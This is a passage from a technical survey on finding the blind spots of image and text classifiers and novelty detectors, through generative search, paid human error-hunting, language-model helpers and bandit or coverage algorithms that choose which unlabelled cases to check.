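| CSI | 8,208 | 6,866 | 3,727 | 3,225 |
| ATOM | 6,203 | 1,522 | 7,517 | 1,240 |
| OE | 5,636 | 1,774 | 5,217 | 1,947 |
| GOOD | 2,141 | 1,609 | 3,558 | 1,720 |
| CEDA | 3,348 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| SNGP | 2,427 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| MD | 69 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

On faces, MinRank puts CSI back ahead of ATOM. The least suspicious face ranked 3,225 for CSI and 1,240 for ATOM. If every chain had found ATOM's least suspicious face, ATOM's AUROC would have been 0.124 instead of 0.771. The same calculation gives about 0.32 for CSI. ATOM's lead may therefore mean only that its least suspicious faces are harder to reach.

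MinRank can also be used to find misses in detectors with a high AUROC. At a 5% false alarm rate, a detector misses any novel image that ranks below about 9,500, so every detector in the table missed at least one unaltered photo in each set. But MinRank depends on a single image, and a longer search can lower MinRank but never raise it, so two MinRanks are comparable only if the searches were the same length.

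Varying images at random lets a tester estimate a detector's average performance. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, did this with detectors that look for missing or wrongly combined parts in photos of products. They left some test photos unaltered and randomly darkened or zoomed out from the rest. The AUROCs of two of the best detectors fell from 0.977 to 0.681 and from 0.964 to 0.623. Photos of correct products were altered too, and many of them received higher anomaly scores than a typical faulty product in an unaltered photo, so much of the drop probably came from false alarms. Yoon and colleagues altered only novel images, so false alarms can't explain the drops they found.

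### What the accepted images have in common

The images can be more useful than either number, because they suggest where a blind spot lies. MD accepted pink and cyan images with high confidence, and the colour search lowered its AUROC to 0.484 on house numbers and 0.064 on faces. ACET tended to accept generated faces with a particular expression, and SSD repeatedly accepted blonde white women. Yoon and colleagues identified these patterns by looking at the images. Confirming one would require collecting a new set of, say, pink images and counting how many the detector misses.

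In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photos of skin lesions without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 novelty detectors on photos that contained them. Detectors usually did better when the ink or chart was similar in colour to the lesions. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. To check that colour was responsible, they recoloured the charts, and turning reddish ones black made most detectors worse at spotting them.

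In chest X-rays the heart is bright, and a detector built on a classifier of enlarged hearts was better at spotting bright squares added to the image than dark ones. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifier, the detector was better at spotting dark squares.

Detectors that use internal features lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average when the colour was dissimilar, compared with 1.5 for those that use the classifier's output. Anthony and colleagues suggest that this is because the Mahalanobis distance, through the spread $\Sigma$, gives little weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot, and changes of colour tend to move the features along those directions. A large change of colour can therefore add little to the score. This may also be why MD accepts pink and cyan images, though nobody has tested that. Such misses can matter,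 since purple ink cut the lesion classifier's accuracy by 20 points.

The three weak detectors have a different blind spot. Earlier work had found that they accept blurry images and images mostly of one colour, and the search returned such images, which is some evidence that the search works. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove a result that helps explain this kind of failure. They study detectors that add noise to an image, remove it with a network trained on familiar images, and use the remaining error as the score. The gap between the average novel and familiar scores has two parts. The first is the extra error the network makes because it wasn't trained on the novel images, and this can never be negative. The second is the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise. If the novel images are easy enough to denoise, the second part is negative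 and outweighs the first, so the detector rates them, on average, as more familiar than the familiar images.

Yoon and colleagues also checked whether the images that fooled one detector would fool another. Images found by searching against other detectors fooled NAE and MD too. Failures transferred most easily between detectors with similar designs, such as GOOD, ACET, CEDA and OE, which all threshold a classifier's confidence, or SSD and CSI, which both use features learned without labels. OE and CSI have little in common, and each caught the images that had fooled the other. Running both would catch these images but raise more false alarms. This doesn't show that the pair is safe, because each search targeted only one detector. A fair test would search for images that both accept.

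### What the generator leaves out or gets wrong

A search can find only images that its generator can produce. A GAN trained on house numbers doesn't make cats, so even a perfect result would leave the detector untested on cats. The generator can also miss parts of its own proxy set. In the SNGP row of the table above, the least suspicious real face ranked 8, but the GAN search got no lower than 13 on average. Either the GAN could not make a face that ranked as low as the real one, or the chains failed to reach it. A tester should therefore score the original photos as well and keep the lowest-ranked of them.

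The search can also make a generator produce images that it normally wouldn't. When Yoon and colleagues sampled from their GANs in the usual way, the images looked almost real, but some points reached during the search produced noise. They found no way to prevent this and kept the noise in their results, reasoning that it was at least novel. Noise that the detector accepts therefore counts as a miss, although a camera is unlikely to record such an image.

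Images that are no longer novel cause more trouble, because the search favors images the detector accepts. If one generated cat image in 1,000 has a stop sign in the background, most chains of 2,000 steps could end on a stop sign, even though the detector is working correctly. Such images may come from the proxy set itself. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined the sets that researchers use to test detectors trained on ImageNet, and found that in some of them more than half of the images contained an object from a familiar class. A generator trained on such a set would learn to draw familiar objects.

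Affine and colour changes mostly avoid this problem, but they can't produce a new cat. When a generator can, a person has to check the images that the search finds. Automatic filters help, and *AnomalyVFM* (2026) uses one because some of the images that its generator was supposed to damage show no damage. But a filter that relies on the same features as the detector may share its blind spots, so it can't replace a person.

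Generated images can also make a detector look better than it is. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) treats being artificial as a kind of novelty in itself. A detector might flag a generated cat because of faint traces left by the generator, but miss a real cat.

### Newer generators

Image generators have improved greatly since 2022, but researchers have mostly used them to make training material for detectors. Dream-OOD, described in Du's *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), makes outliers with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds a language model that can interpret images. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the detector of the same name, steers a diffusion model towards images with higher novelty scores.

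A tester can't just reverse Gao and colleagues' method, because steering towards lower scores would lead to familiar images. Something other than the score has to keep the images novel, and Evaluation-via-Generation uses the proxy set for this.

Image editors offer another way to make realistic novel images, since an instruction can specify what makes the image novel. Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection under Data Scarcity*, use one to test detectors of damaged products. A language model looks up how an object typically wears or breaks and writes editing instructions for damage at four levels of severity. The editor adds the damage to a photo of an intact object, and software restores the original pixels everywhere else. The researchers discarded 10% to 20% of the results as unusable.

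They then checked whether these images predict performance on real damage, using 15 kinds of object and material for which real photos exist. For each kind, they chose the detector settings that did best on the artificial images and measured how far the AUROC on real damage fell below that of the best possible settings. The shortfall averaged 0.016 when they used only the mildest damage, and 0.024 or 0.025 at each of the other three levels. When they instead used the real test photos to pick the best single choice of settings for all 15 kinds, the shortfall was 0.029. This supports testing on cases near the limit of what a detector can catch, since severe damage is so easy to detect that it doesn't help distinguish good settings from bad ones. Realism also mattered in a smaller comparison, where the shortfall was 0.027 with cruder artificial damage and 0.010 with the edited photos.

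Pröll and colleagues also checked whether the detectors could pick up traces of the generator. For a camera system that monitors a hydroelectric turbine, they had the editor produce images of undamaged parts and tested whether the detectors could tell them from real photos. The AUROC was 0.583, close to the 0.5 that would mean no detectable trace. For artificial damage, the AUROC was 0.980 overall but only 0.867 for the mildest cavitation, the pitting that collapsing bubbles cause. They had no photos of real damage to the turbine, so the system's true miss rate remains unknown.

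These tests produce hard images without searching for the worst ones. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) searches for images that cause errors in software that draws road maps from a car's cameras. Its method finds the point in a diffusion model's space that reproduces a real driving scene, then looks nearby for scenes that make the software draw the map wrong. One constraint keeps the road layout fixed, and another favours plausible changes, such as those to shadows and road texture. The same method could target a novelty score, but a tester would first have to decide which shadows make a road novel.

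Researchers still test even new detectors built on diffusion models the older way, on fixed pairs of datasets. Javid and colleagues evaluate their finished detector this way, although they rotate and flip familiar images to choose which layer of the network it should use.

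## Paying people to find confident mistakes

Engineers can pay people to come up with test inputs that a generator wouldn't produce. For example, a person might think to test a traffic-sign detector on a picture of a pizza box, which a generator trained on photos of cats would never produce. In most research on this, people look for confident mistakes by a classifier, which are not always misses by a novelty detector.

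### Why random checks find so few

Attenberg and colleagues built Beat the Machine to test classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. One classifier detected hate speech, which appeared on less than 0.1% of pages. If it labeled a hateful page as harmless, the company usually never found out, so people had to search for these mistakes.

Suppose that 0.1% of pages are hateful and that the classifier is right about 95% of the pages of each kind. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its arithmetic only works for 95% accuracy.) A random sample of 20,000 pages then contains 20 hateful ones, and the classifier passes one of them. To find it, people have to read all 20,000 pages, and they will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly blocked. Reading only the pages that the classifier passed barely helps, because about 19,000 remain.

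Companies often check the pages on which the classifier is least sure. This finds more errors per page, but they are known unknowns.

### Getting the pay right

In the first version of Beat the Machine, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, submitted the URLs of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five URLs, plus up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier. Trusted judges, hired separately, supplied the true labels. Workers waited from a few minutes to a few hours for a verdict, so they couldn't tell which of their ideas were working.

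Attenberg and colleagues then had the software show the classifier's answer immediately. A worker who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into cash once a judge agreed with the worker. The company mostly wanted hateful pages that the classifier had wrongly passed, but workers soon noticed that harmless pages it had wrongly blocked paid the same and were much easier to find. Some workers also cheated by submitting random addresses and claiming every time that the classifier was wrong.

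The next version split the job into two tasks. In the first, workers had to find hateful pages that the classifier passed, and in the second, harmless pages that it blocked. This made some cheating easy to catch without a judge. If a worker on the first task submitted a page that the classifier clearly labelled hateful, the software could reject it immediately.

In the final version, the bonus also rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, whereas a flat bonus had paid as much for a borderline page as for a confident mistake. A mistake made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one made with 75% confidence earned less. Workers also got a small bonus for some pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page that it rated only 60% likely to be hateful.

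An engineer could use the same scheme to look for a novelty detector's misses. Workers would submit photos that contain no traffic sign, the software would show each photo's novelty score, and the bonus would rise as the score fell further below the threshold. The judges would have to confirm that each photo was novel. The engineer might also want to pay more for dangerous misses, since Beat the Machine's bonus did not depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

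### What the workers found

Attenberg and colleagues compared the workers' submissions with a more common check, in which students inspected random pages drawn in equal numbers from each band of the classifier's confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the submissions were errors, compared with 9% of the students' pages. For a second classifier, which looked for adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the students' errors were near misses.

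None of these percentages is the classifier's error rate. The workers chose pages because they expected the classifier to fail on them, so the 27% measures how often they were right. The students' 9% overstates the error rate because equal bands give uncertain pages far more weight than they have on the web.

The comparison also counts only the pages that people checked, not the time workers spent searching for pages to submit, so it doesn't show that Beat the Machine finds more errors per hour.

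Attenberg and colleagues found better evidence that the workers' finds were more than isolated oddities. They trained a new model to distinguish the two kinds of error the workers had found, and it did well on examples held out of its training. This suggests the errors fall into patterns, as they would if they came from blind spots. But the model did poorly on the errors the students had found, and a model trained on those did poorly on the workers' finds. The two methods seem to reach different parts of the web, which is a reason to use both.

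### Showing people how the model decides

Workers in Beat the Machine saw the classifier's answers but had to guess how it reached them. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, gave workers a simple rule that approximated how a classifier reached its confident answers, and asked them for counterexamples. For a classifier of film reviews, the rule might be that a review is positive if it contains "best" and doesn't contain "bad". A worker could answer with "The best thing about this film is that it ends", which fits the rule but is negative.

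Each worker starts with a real text that fits the rule and that the classifier confidently labels positive. If the text is actually negative, the worker has found a confident mistake. Otherwise, the worker tries to edit the text so that it is negative but still fits the rule, and can give up if this is impossible. The program then checks whether the classifier still confidently labels the edited text positive.

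Vandenhof and Law gave one point for each confident mistake found and subtracted a fixed amount for each action a worker took. They compared the total with the score of Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm, which chooses cases from an existing pool for people to label. Contradict the Machine scored 67.5% higher on film reviews, 32.1% higher on food reviews and 68.5% higher on text messages. Part of its advantage is that workers can find mistakes outside the pool by writing their own cases.

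The rules made a large difference on the food reviews and text messages, but not on the film reviews, where they predicted the classifier's output poorly. It confidently labelled as positive only 60.7% of the cases that fitted those rules. The program also used a bandit algorithm, which favours rules that have worked before while still trying others, but choosing rules at random did about as well.

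These results come from favourable conditions. The classifiers looked only at which words a text contained, so short rules about words suited them. Vandenhof and Law also removed a cluster of similar texts from each training set to ensure there were enough confident mistakes to find.

People can also describe what a model should have noticed. *What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that mistakes a kitchen for a conference room. Workers look at a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the answer and name what they see there, a chair and the ceiling. Other workers list the microwave, oven, counter and sink as the things that identify the room to a person. Comparing the lists suggests that the classifier overlooks kitchen equipment. The software then flags similar images on which the classifier is confident.

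With 300 images annotated from each of two collections, this method outperformed Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm by 31% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that are confident mistakes, and recall is the share of confident mistakes that the method flags. Asking what the model should know improved both by 5% over the heat-map task alone. Here too the researchers had planted many of the blind spots, for example by removing ovens from the kitchen training data.

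### How long it takes to find a failure

When failures are very rare, a tester can measure how long a person takes to find one. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* with a classifier that screened the next sentence of a story and was supposed to block it if a character got hurt. In one failure, a character insisted that he was fine, another told him to look at his hand, and the classifier let through the next sentence: "It's your only one!"

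Contractors wrote passages like this with or without software tools. The tools highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tools listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. This process resembles a gradient attack on an image, except that a person has to make sure the passage still describes an injury.

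The table gives the average number of minutes per failure, with 95% confidence intervals. The second classifier had trained on earlier finds.

| Classifier | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| Retrained | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Random checking would have taken far longer. Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 described an injury, and the original classifier missed 2 of those. At that rate, someone would have to read about 50,000 random passages to find each miss. The retrained classifier also missed 2. The time to find a failure roughly doubled after retraining with no visible change in the miss rate, but two misses are too few to rule out a halving.

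The times also depend on who is searching. The contractors tended to write borderline cases, especially against the retrained classifier. In the worst of ten that one researcher rated, the passage only implied that a character's father had died earlier. Any injury that got past the classifier counted, however slight, so the contractors had little reason to look for serious ones. Members of the research team found more blatant failures using the same tools with different tactics. A figure of 26 minutes therefore means little unless the tester also reports who searched, what tools they had and what counted as a failure.

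### Deciding which finds are mistakes

Someone has to confirm each find, and people often disagree. Ziegler and colleagues had two other contractors label every passage written with the tools, and a third if they disagreed. Of the 1,584 passages in the test set, 84% turned out to describe an injury.

Disagreement was much more common in CATS4ML, a competition that Google Research ran for four months. Participants searched Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million photos, for ones that image classifiers would get wrong. A participant scored points when human raters disagreed with the average answer of several models.

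Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) report in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* that ten people submitted 10,668 different pairs of a photo and a label, using 23 labels such as "bird", "muffin" and "nurse". For each pair, 19 raters in the United States, India and Canada said whether the label applied. Another 14 raters then looked at 8,326 of the pairs, mostly ones that a model seemed to have got wrong or that had divided the first group. Parrish and colleagues called a pair clear if at least 66% of the raters gave the same yes or no answer.

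By this standard 38.5% of the pairs were ambiguous, including more than half of those labelled "bird". Raters disagreed about whether the label applied to a painting of a bird, a team mascot or a roast chicken. For one drawing, 92% of the American raters said it was a bird, while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure. The wording of the question also affected the verdict. The first group judged whether the label was in the image and the second whether a machine's answer was correct, and the verdict differed for 35.8% of the pairs that both groups rated. Only 15 of these pairs went from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse, and the rest moved between clear and ambiguous.

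That left 6,564 clear pairs. Of these, 72.8% fooled at least one of six Google classifiers and 10.8% fooled all six. Raters most often attributed the errors shared by all six to visual resemblance, such as between a bat and a bird. But Parrish and colleagues counted wrong answers at any level of confidence, so some of these errors may be known unknowns.

Only 45% of the participants' submissions were clear mistakes by at least one classifier. The organisers couldn't have separated these from the ambiguous pairs if only one judge had reviewed each submission. A tester looking for misses by a novelty detector will have the same problem with borderline novelty, such as a child's drawing of a stop sign.

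### What people don't think of

People searching for mistakes cover only the places where they choose to look. CATS4ML participants could pick any of the 23 labels, and 26% of their pairs were for "bird". Only 45 pairs were for "nurse". Parrish and colleagues suggest that the collection may contain more birds and that birds are easy to browse for. Forty-five pairs are almost no evidence of how well the classifiers recognise nurses. Giving each label its own task and budget would spread the effort more evenly. Beat the Machine did something similar for its two kinds of error.

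People also judge strangeness by their own experience. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Perspective* that a photo may look unusual to a person even though the model was trained on many like it. Their annotation tool therefore shows each photo next to typical examples of its class and similar-looking photos from other classes, and in their experiments this made workers faster and more accurate at spotting unusual images. The tool can't help with inputs that nobody thinks to collect. For example, few people would guess that a novelty detector accepts pink and cyan images, and it took an automatic search to find that out.

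Expertise can help people imagine a wider range of cases. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis describes building a system to detect financial misconduct. His team already had records of past cases, so it asked independent financial analysts to invent kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet. He argues that people are good at this because they know more about the world than a dataset contains.

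### Language models as searchers

A language model is a much cheaper source of ideas. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with 168 people. Both started from texts that a smaller model had confidently misclassified, usually after a program had swapped a word or changed some characters. They suggested two possible causes of each mistake and wrote new texts to match each cause. The researchers then retrained the smaller model on the new texts and counted how many confident mistakes it still made.

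Paying the people cost $1,072, and using GPT-3.5 cost $46. The table shows the average drop in confident mistakes, calculated from the published counts. Each figure covers four tests, with two small models and two ways of altering the text.

| Task | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same thing? | 44% | 28% |
| Is a film review positive? | 19% | 24% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 3% | 19% |

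Lippmann and colleagues report overall reductions of 15.78% for people and 22.37% for GPT-3.5. Pooling the mistakes from all 12 tests produces similar figures, but it gives the most weight to question answering, where people did badly because several of them hadn't understood the task. Weighting the tests equally gives 21.7% and 23.4%, which removes most of the gap. But one person noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed.

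This experiment measured how useful the new texts were for retraining, not how many new mistakes each side could find per hour or per dollar. GPT-3.5 is much weaker than current language models, so the comparison probably understates what a model could do now. The price gap alone makes it sensible to have a language model propose candidates and to keep people for tasks they know well.

Using language models to supply the labels is riskier. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers of TikTok hate speech trained on labels from people with classifiers trained on labels from language models. With human labels, a classifier made between 2% and 14% of its errors with more than 90% confidence. The range was 11% to 30% with labels from a GPT model and 21% to 39% with labels from a Qwen model. This held even for classifiers that made fewer errors in total. A team that saves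 money by using language models for labels may therefore leave more unknown unknowns for its searchers to find.

Language models are also unreliable judges of cases that people find hard. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested five models on 100 cases and found that they disagreed with the human consensus on 4% to 10% of the cases where people were confident and on 24% to 48% of those where people were unsure. Some of the unsure cases may have no right answer. A search for mistakes tends to turn up many hard cases, so a tester who uses a language model as the judge should have several people look at any find that isn't clear-cut.

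## Choosing which unlabelled cases to have checked

Sometimes plenty of real test cases already exist and lack only labels, so nobody needs to invent any. A company that runs a traffic-sign classifier might store a million camera images, each with the classifier's answer and confidence. Some of the confident answers are wrong. If the company can pay for only a few hundred labels, it has to choose which images to have labelled.

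Lakkaraju and colleagues designed the first algorithm for choosing which unlabelled cases to check. The tester names a critical class, one where a wrong answer is harmful, and pools every case that the model assigns to it with confidence above some threshold. The tester can then ask an oracle for up to $B$ labels, one at a time, and use each answer to choose the next case. The search needs neither the training data nor the model's internals, so a hospital could run it on a diagnostic tool it had bought.

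The same set-up would work for finding a novelty detector's misses. The pool would contain inputs the detector accepted, and the oracle would say whether each is novel. The searches below all look for wrong answers rather than misses.

### Treating groups of cases as slot machines

In Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm, checking a case $x$ earns the utility

$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[o(x) \ne c] - \gamma\,\mathrm{cost}(x)$$

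where $o(x)$ is the oracle's label, $c$ is the critical class, and the first term is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. They set $\gamma$ to 0.2. Every image cost 1 to label, so a mistake earned 0.8 and a correct answer lost 0.2. For texts, the cost rose with length.

Before any labels are collected, the algorithm divides the pool into groups of cases with similar features and similar confidence. A short rule defines each group, for example that one patch of an image is present and another is absent, so a person can see what the cases have in common. Finding the best division is computationally intractable, so the algorithm adds rules one at a time, favouring short ones that cover many similar cases.

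Choosing between the groups is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The algorithm checks one random case from each group. After that, it always draws from the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar u_t(i) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log \sum_k N_t(k)}{N_t(i)}}$$

Here $\bar u_t(i)$ is the group's average utility so far and $N_t(i)$ is the number of checks made in it, with older checks discounted in both. The second term is large for groups with few checks, so the algorithm occasionally returns to them.

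The discount is there because a group's odds change as the search uses it up. Suppose a group of 20 photos contains 8 white dogs that the model calls cats. If the first 8 checks find 7 of them, the group looks excellent, but the remaining 12 photos contain only one more. So at step $t$ the algorithm multiplies a result from an earlier step $j$ by

$$\vartheta^i_{j,t} = \frac{\text{cases left in group } i \text{ at step } t}{\text{cases left in group } i \text{ at step } j}$$

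A result from when the group had 16 photos left counts half as much once only 8 are left. If the search hasn't touched the group since, the result keeps its full weight. (The paper's text describes this ratio upside down, but its formula is right.)

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 photos of cats and dogs. They used half for training, and kept only the black dogs and the non-black cats from that half. The critical class was "cat", the confidence threshold was 0.65, and the search could check 20% of the pool. One group contained white chihuahuas, another white cats and a third brown dogs. The search checked few of the white cats, which the classifier mostly got right. It often checked brown dogs, and it checked chihuahuas until none were left.

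The bandit collected more utility than checking cases at random, checking the cases the model was least confident about, or checking the cases least similar to the training data. The last rule amounts to letting a distance-based novelty detector pick the cases, and it did worse than the bandit even though it used training data that the bandit never had.

### What the search takes for granted

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that the mistakes cluster and that the features available to the search show where the clusters are. If white dogs were spread evenly over all the groups, finding one would give no clue to where the next one was, so picking a group by its record, or by any other learned rule, would be no better than picking at random. This could happen because the model's mistakes are scattered, or because the tester's features don't record colour, in which case the white dogs form a blind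 spot that the search can't detect.

To see how concentrated the mistakes were, Lakkaraju and colleagues computed the entropy of their distribution over the groups. The entropy is 0 if one group contains every mistake and 3 bits if eight groups share them equally. The measured entropy was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. But this calculation needs the true label of every case in the pool, so a tester with a real pool can't do it in advance. The conditions were also favourable, because in three of the four datasets the researchers had created the blind spots themselves by removing coherent groups from the training data. The fourth used a more natural change, from reviews of electronics to reviews of books.

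### Rewarding variety

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that the bandit's utility function gives near copies of old mistakes the same value as new kinds of mistake. For example, a sixth white chihuahua labelled as a cat counts as much as the first, though an engineer who has seen five learns little from another. The utility also doesn't depend on whether a mistake shows how far a blind spot extends, or on how common the input is.

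The bandit makes the problem worse, because its best policy is to keep drawing from the group with the most mistakes. Bansal and Weld repeated the cats-and-dogs test with a classifier that had seen no black cats in training, this time looking for cats labelled as dogs. Most of the first five mistakes an ideal bandit returned were tabbies near a cage.

They proposed a utility that depends on how well the mistakes found so far, $S$, cover the whole pool:

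$$U = \sum_{x \in \text{pool}} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S} \mathrm{sim}(x,q)$$

The weight $c_x$ is the model's confidence on case $x$. The similarity is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Each case in the pool therefore counts as explained to the extent that it resembles the nearest known mistake.

Suppose the pool has three cases, all mistakes made with 90% confidence. Two are white chihuahuas with a similarity of 0.9, and the third is a brown dog with a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Finding the first chihuahua adds $0.9 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.1) = 1.8$. After that, the second chihuahua would add only 0.09, while the brown dog would add 0.81. Bansal and Weld prove that such diminishing returns hold in general, meaning that the more cases a search has already checked, the less any further case can add.

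Choosing the best $B$ cases is intractable, even for someone who knows where all the mistakes are. But because of diminishing returns, someone with that knowledge can get within a constant factor of the best possible result by always taking the case with the largest gain. Bansal and Weld used this greedy search as their benchmark.

A real search has to estimate which cases are mistakes. Theirs begins with an estimate $\phi_0$ based on the model's confidence. After $n$ checks in a group have turned up $m$ mistakes, the estimate for cases in that group becomes

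$$\phi = \frac{\lambda\phi_0 + m}{\lambda + n}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the labels override the starting value. With $\lambda = 5$ and $\phi_0 = 0.2$, four mistakes in five checks raise the estimate to 0.5. The search then picks the case with the highest expected gain, which is $\phi$ times the utility the case would add if it were a mistake.

| Pool | Utility gained over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing search's utility |
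|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, objective or subjective | 24.1% | 63.1% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| Book reviews, with a model trained on electronics | 41.9% | 73.5% |
| Photos of cats and dogs | 46.4% | 48.3% |

On average, coverage search reached 60.9% of the all-knowing search's utility. It unsurprisingly beat the bandit, which was designed to maximise something else. Checking the least confident cases is a more demanding comparison, and it needs no clever algorithm. Bansal and Weld reported that coverage search did better than this on all four datasets, but later tests cast doubt on that result.

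### Mistakes that the confidence already predicts

If a model is well calibrated, 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are wrong. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, argue that finding these errors may show only that the model works as expected. Both earlier searches used a confidence threshold of 0.65, so they could score well by finding such errors.

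Maurer and Bennette's alternative is the standardized discovery ratio (SDR), which divides the number of errors found by the number that the model's confidence predicts for the cases checked:

$$\mathrm{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{q \in Q}(1-c_q)}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of cases checked. The SDR is adapted from a ratio in medical statistics that compares the number of deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk. If a tester checks 100 cases with an average confidence of 0.8, the expected number of errors is 20, so finding 26 gives an SDR of 1.3.

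Ranking two searches by SDR can reverse their ranking by number of errors found. One search checks 100 cases at 66% confidence and finds 34 errors, exactly as many as predicted. Another checks 100 cases at 95% confidence and finds 15 errors, where the confidence predicts 5. The first search finds more errors, but its SDR is 1 and the second's is 3, because the second found cases on which the stated confidence is badly wrong.

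Maurer and Bennette reason that people can plan for errors whose rate they know. That is true for an operator who acts on the model's confidence, for example by sending every answer below 90% to a person, but not for a car that brakes whenever "stop" is the most probable label. For that car, a predictable error at 70% confidence is as dangerous as a surprising one at 99%, so the number of errors matters more than the SDR.

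The ratio is also unstable at very high confidence. Fifty cases at 99.9% confidence have 0.05 expected errors, so a single error gives an SDR of 20. Testers should therefore report the counts along with the ratio. The SDR also requires a confidence that can be read as a probability, which most novelty scores can't. A Mahalanobis distance of 600, for example, doesn't give an expected number of misses. A tester would first have to label a sample of accepted inputs to learn how often those with a given score are novel.

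### Coverage search loses on its own measure

Maurer and Bennette reran coverage search on the four datasets that Bansal and Weld had published. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 cases from each dataset and allowed 100 checks per sample. On all four datasets, checking the cases the model was least confident about typically yielded more coverage utility than coverage search did.

They trace this to the formula, which applies the weight $c_x$ to the cases near a mistake, not to the mistake itself. A mistake made with 66% confidence therefore adds as much to the score as one made with 99% if the cases around them are similar. Mistakes near the threshold are easier to find, so the quickest way to get a high score is to find many of them.

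The two papers contradict each other, and neither explains why. The rerun is probably more reliable, because greedy searches are sensitive to which cases are in the pool and Maurer and Bennette averaged over many pools. *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Dong, Zhang and Demartini, 2020) also supports the rerun. On the cats and dogs images, coverage search found about as many confident mistakes as checking the least confident cases did.

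Maurer and Bennette's own search borrows from the problem of placing warehouses so that no customer is far from one. Its facility-location utility is

$$W = \sum_{q \in S} \log\frac{1}{1-c_q} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in \text{pool}} \min_{q \in S} d(x,q)$$

where $n$ is the size of the pool and $d$ is the distance between two cases. The first term rewards the confidence of the mistakes themselves, so one made at 70% earns 1.2 and one made at 99% earns 4.6. The quantity $1/(1-c)$ is the number of checks one would expect to need at that confidence before finding an error, and the logarithm stops the search from spending its whole budget on the rarest ones. The second term is a penalty for leaving parts of the pool far from any known mistake.

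The search estimates where the mistakes are by fitting a logistic regression to the labels collected so far, using each case's features and confidence. It refits the regression after every check.

On the two sets of film texts, where the models were most overconfident just above the threshold, all the searches had similar SDRs. On the book reviews and the photos, where overconfidence was most common at higher confidence, facility-location search usually did best. Its median SDR on the photos was 1.2 times that of coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. Facility-location search doesn't always score highest on its own measure, facility-location utility. On the objective and subjective sentences, checking the least confident cases scored slightly higher.

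### Using an attack to decide what to check

The step-by-step attacks on images can also help choose which unaltered images to label. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, measure how much they have to change each image before the classifier's answer changes. Some images need much less change than others about which the classifier was equally confident. The researchers suspect that the classifier relies on fragile clues in these images, such as a light background, and is therefore overconfident.

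Their search works as follows:

1. For each image in the pool, run an attack that looks for the smallest change that gives a different answer. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently, such as one buried in noise, and moves it towards the original while the answer stays different.
2. Measure the average change per pixel, and fit a smooth curve that predicts this change from the classifier's confidence.
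3. Subtract the prediction from the actual change to get the adversarial distance.
4. Ask the oracle to label the original images, starting with the lowest adversarial distance.

The first three steps use no true labels. The attack needs only the classifier's answers, but the tester has to query the classifier many times for each image.

Bennette and colleagues tested this on three classifiers with different faults. One was trained without any images of black cats, one was trained to classify faces by gender on colour photos but tested on greyscale ones, and one was trained for too long on photos of footwear. They first adjusted each classifier's confidence using held-out data, so that a high SDR would not merely reflect the poor calibration common in neural networks. Each search checked 50 images from a pool of 2,000, and they repeated this 1,000 times.

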